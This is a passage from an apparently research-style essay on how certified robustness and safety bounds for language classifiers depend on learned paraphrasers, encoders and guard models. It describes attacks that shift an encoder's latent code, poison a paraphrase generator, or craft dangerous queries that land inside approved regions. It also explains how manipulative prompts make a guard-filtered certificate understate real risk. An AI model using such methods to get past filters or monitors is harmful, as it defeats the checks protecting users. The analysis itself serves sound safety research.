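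The wording of the question also affects these figures. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking people whether a change preserves the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than whether two texts are "similar", since people may call texts similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) separates an attack's raw success rate from its success rate after human annotators have judged whether the meaning is preserved. In the worked example, these rates would be 3.95% and 0.95%. Measuring the effect of the search itself would also require annotating a random sample of the same attack's outputs, including those that didn't change the classifier's answer.

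### Attacks on the encoder and the generator

An attacker can also cause new mistakes instead of looking for existing ones. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, made small changes to images so that an encoder placed them in the wrong part of the latent space. In their scenario, a sender uses a variational autoencoder to compress a picture into a code, which a receiver decodes. The attacker gives the sender an altered picture that still looks like a kitten but decodes to something else, such as a request to send money. Their most direct method adjusts the kitten picture until its code nearly matches the code of the picture the attacker wants the receiver to see.

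A learned perturbation set that uses such an encoder centres its latent ball on the code of x. When an attacker has altered x in this way, the ball surrounds the code of a different input, and the generator fills S(x) with variations of that input. A proof about S(x) may still be correct, but it does not apply to rewordings of x.

How serious this is depends on who chooses x. Outsiders can't tamper with x if developers build their sets once, around their own test sentences, but any user can if the system builds a set around each user's message to report whether its answer is stable. In an approval system, an attacker would try to write a dangerous query whose vector lies inside a region of approved ones, deliberately looking for the embedding errors that Casadio and colleagues count as accidents. Someone who can tamper with the generator's training data doesn't need to control x, because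 a few false paraphrase pairs may be enough to add spurious members to every set.

Several defences against adversarial images use generative models to clean up the input before classifying it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, warns against naively favouring such defences, because attackers can target the generative model too. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) describes attacks on the latent code instead of the image. A small shift in the code makes the decoder produce a badly degraded picture, or nearly the same picture for a whole batch of codes. A latent ball around the original code contains the shifted code if its radius is larger than the shift, so a certificate over that ball must also cover the degraded output.

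The paper on latent attacks proposes adversarial training to make autoencoders more robust. For images, the training examples can come from a small pixel ball. For text, making an encoder robust to rewording requires a set of rewordings, but the encoder was supposed to help define that set. One could avoid this circularity by training the encoder on a limited hand-written set, such as typos and reviewed synonyms, but its behaviour on other rewordings would remain unknown. No one seems to have tried a latent attack on a certified text set, perhaps because so few of these sets exist.

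### What is different about a written rule

People who write rules by hand make mistakes too, so one might reply that the sceptics' objection applies to every specification. In an example from outside paraphrasing, Koomullil tested a gate for AI agents that manage files. The gate allowed an action only after a proof checker confirmed that the action satisfied written rules, such as a limit on the number of deletions. It blocked 12 of 18 unsafe actions. Of the other six, five were deletions within the limit, and one moved a recently modified file, which the rules for that task did not forbid. The gate blocked every action that broke a stated rule, but the rules did not cover everything that was unsafe.

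The gate's log showed which rule was too loose or missing in each case. Someone can tighten or add that rule, and the error won't come back unless someone undoes the change. When a learned set includes a text that doesn't belong, there is no such rule to fix. The developer has to retrain the generator or add a filter, and either may introduce other mistakes.

A person can also read a written list of substitutes in advance. Jia and colleagues allow up to eight substitutes for each of 50,000 words, or at most 400,000 pairs. At five seconds per pair, reading them all would be tedious but possible, taking one person about 560 hours. The reader would probably notice that "amateurish" was paired with "enthusiastic". But there are far too many combinations of substitutions to read, so the list could still permit sentences whose meaning has changed.

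Attackers can also search a written list for mistakes, so the difference is one of degree. But a list has a fixed number of wrong pairs, which people can delete as they find them, whereas a generator can make new mistakes for every new sentence. At an error rate of 0.1%, a set of a million texts would contain about a thousand that don't belong, and correcting those wouldn't necessarily help with the next sentence.

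### Ending the chain with people

In ordinary testing, people can end the regress with fairly little work. In the worked example, a reviewer has to read only the paraphrases that changed the classifier's answer, about 40 of the 1,000. The search has already concentrated the generator's mistakes among these. After the review, about 10 real failures remain.

Reviewing the set behind a certificate is harder. If the proof succeeds, the classifier gives the same answer on every text in S(x), so reviewers can't use changed answers to find paraphrases whose meaning has drifted and have to read S(x) itself. At ten seconds each, reading 1,000 paraphrases takes almost three hours per original sentence, and the guarantee then covers only those paraphrases. Reviewers also disagree, as Chataigner and colleagues' annotators did about synonyms, so someone has to decide how to handle borderline cases.

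When the set is too large to read, one can test it on a sample of new rewordings written by people. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that researchers can collect several hundred of these. The target was a classifier that labels statements as truthful or deceptive. Each of 330 participants edited one statement, trying to make a truthful one appear deceptive or a deceptive one appear truthful while keeping its meaning. They could make up to ten modifications and had to stay within 20 words of the original length.

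If none of 330 independent rewordings caused a failure, the failure rate for such rewordings would be below about 0.9% at 95% confidence. Researchers could also use the same texts to test the set's coverage, though no one seems to have audited a set this way yet.

People trying to fool a classifier may change a text's meaning to succeed, just as a trained generator may. If the audit keeps only their successful edits, it will favor those that changed the meaning by mistake. It would be better to include every participant's first attempt, along with rewordings from people who aren't trying to fool anything, and to have others judge whether the meaning stayed the same. The texts also have to be new, because they no longer give an independent estimate once developers have adjusted the generator or classifier to handle them. Even a good audit can't prove that the classifier handles rare wordings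 correctly, and an attacker can try far more than ten edits to find one that it gets wrong.

### Naming the paraphraser as an assumption

An alternative to testing the paraphraser is to state in the certificate that it relies on the paraphraser. Koomullil does this in a May 2026 preprint from the company Ascendr. His certificates are proofs in Lean 4, a system whose small core program checks every step. Lean can also list all the assumptions a proof depends on. Koomullil sorts these into four groups: Lean's own logical axioms, standard mathematics that still needs formalising, cryptographic assumptions, and judgments made by models or people. He expects further formal work could eliminate the mathematical and cryptographic assumptions, but judgments about natural language will remain.

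One of them, ParaphraseOracle, assumes that the texts listed as keeping the meaning do keep it and that those listed as changing it do change it. Koomullil asks anyone who uses such a certificate to maintain evidence for this assumption, check that inputs resemble the paraphraser's training data, and repeat the evaluation every quarter and whenever the paraphraser changes.

The theorem that uses this assumption applies to search engines that compare vectors of length 1. Let R be the largest distance between a query's vector and the vector of any listed paraphrase. Then replacing the query with a listed paraphrase changes its similarity score for any document by at most R. If the query's score for a document exceeds the retrieval threshold by more than R, every listed paraphrase retrieves that document too.

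This theorem still holds when the list contains an error. A drifted paraphrase can only increase R or leave it the same, so fewer decisions may pass the test. Any decision that does pass also stays the same for the drifted text, even if that text should have retrieved something else.

In Koomullil's pilot, the encoders placed every paraphrase closer to the original than every meaning-changing edit for 20–30% of short queries and 98–100% of long texts. These percentages do not measure the share of valid certificates.

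The evidence for the labels also came from models. On the short queries, the lowest Cohen's kappa between any two judges was 0.887, and Koomullil concludes that the labels are reliable. But three models can agree and be wrong, and one of the judges, GPT-5-mini, came from the same developer as GPT-5, which wrote the variants. Stating the assumption lets readers reject it, but doesn't prove it.

### Specifications that contain neural networks

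Another approach puts the fallible model inside the property that the verifier has to prove. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network f that drives a car and should brake at stop signs. Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, so they train a specification network g to recognise one. The property is then

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

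To prove it, they write the calculation of every neuron in both networks as a constraint, add the requirement that the property fails, and ask the verifier Marabou to find an input that satisfies everything. If no such input exists, the property holds for all inputs. (Their theorem states this condition the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

Xie and colleagues tried the method on small networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. For the signs, they proved that whenever the specification network g detected a particular sign, the classifier named the same one. For the digits, they found counterexamples to the corresponding property in every test except one, which ran out of time. The property would also hold if g never detected anything, so such a proof means little unless we know how often g recognises real signs.

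Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network, g, on different data from f, the network being verified, and preferably with a different architecture. Suppose each network misses 2% of stop signs. If their errors are independent, g recognises 98% of the signs that f misses, and each of these is a counterexample to the property being checked. If both miss the same signs, the property may hold for every input while the car ignores one stop sign in 50. Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks. This would stop developers from choosing a convenient one, but any signs the official network missed would go unchecked in every car.

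For text, g could be a network that compares two sentences, and the property would be that h(x′) = h(x) whenever g classifies x′ as meaning the same as x. This needs no generator, because g alone defines S(x). But the verifier would search every input that g accepts for one that h labels differently from x, so the question about water would again be a counterexample if g wrongly accepted it. A complete verifier would find a counterexample even if the only ones were inputs that g had wrongly accepted.

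Many of these mistakes would involve inputs that no one would ever write. Xie and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested whether a digit classifier was always confident, because most counterexamples looked like random noise. They then restricted the property to images that an autoencoder could reconstruct accurately, and the counterexamples they show look much more like digits. But the autoencoder is also a learned model, and Kos and colleagues attack autoencoders. The proof does not show that g recognises the right things or that the autoencoder accepts the right inputs.

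### Safety bounds relative to a guard model

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use a learned model to define safety rather than paraphrase. Their certificates limit the risk that a language model gives an unsafe answer. For a prompt x and an answer y, they define the risk as

R_G(x, y) = 1 − G("safe" | x, y),

where G is a guard model and G("safe" | x, y) is the score it gives to the label "safe". While the language model writes, the system submits each completed claim to G. If the claim seems too risky, the system usually deletes it and lets the model try again.

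To obtain a certificate, Kang and colleagues run the system on a set of calibration prompts, measure the average risk, and compute an upper limit at a chosen confidence level. If the measured risk on 1,000 prompts is 0, their formula gives a limit of about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The formula assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, which an attacker can easily prevent.

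The same guard model filters the answers and measures their risk, so any unsafe answer it misses passes the filter and counts as safe. Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their basic algorithm produces the same distribution of answers as discarding every answer the guard model rejects. One condition is that once an answer contains an unsafe claim, it counts as unsafe however it continues.

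Suppose a set of manipulative prompts makes 90% of the model's unfiltered answers unsafe. The guard model, G, accepts all the safe answers and misses 5% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 unfiltered answers, users would receive 100 safe ones and 45 unsafe ones, so 31% of the answers they receive would be unsafe. If G is fully confident in each answer it accepts, the measured risk is 0, even when the calibration prompts are equally manipulative. The certificate would still give a limit of 0.3%, which would be correct under its own definition of risk.

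A bound on the real risk has to include the probability that the system delivers an unsafe answer that G accepts. To estimate that probability, people have to judge a sample of the answers the system delivers. The guard model's miss rate on a standard benchmark isn't enough, because the 5% rate in this example rises to 31% after filtering.
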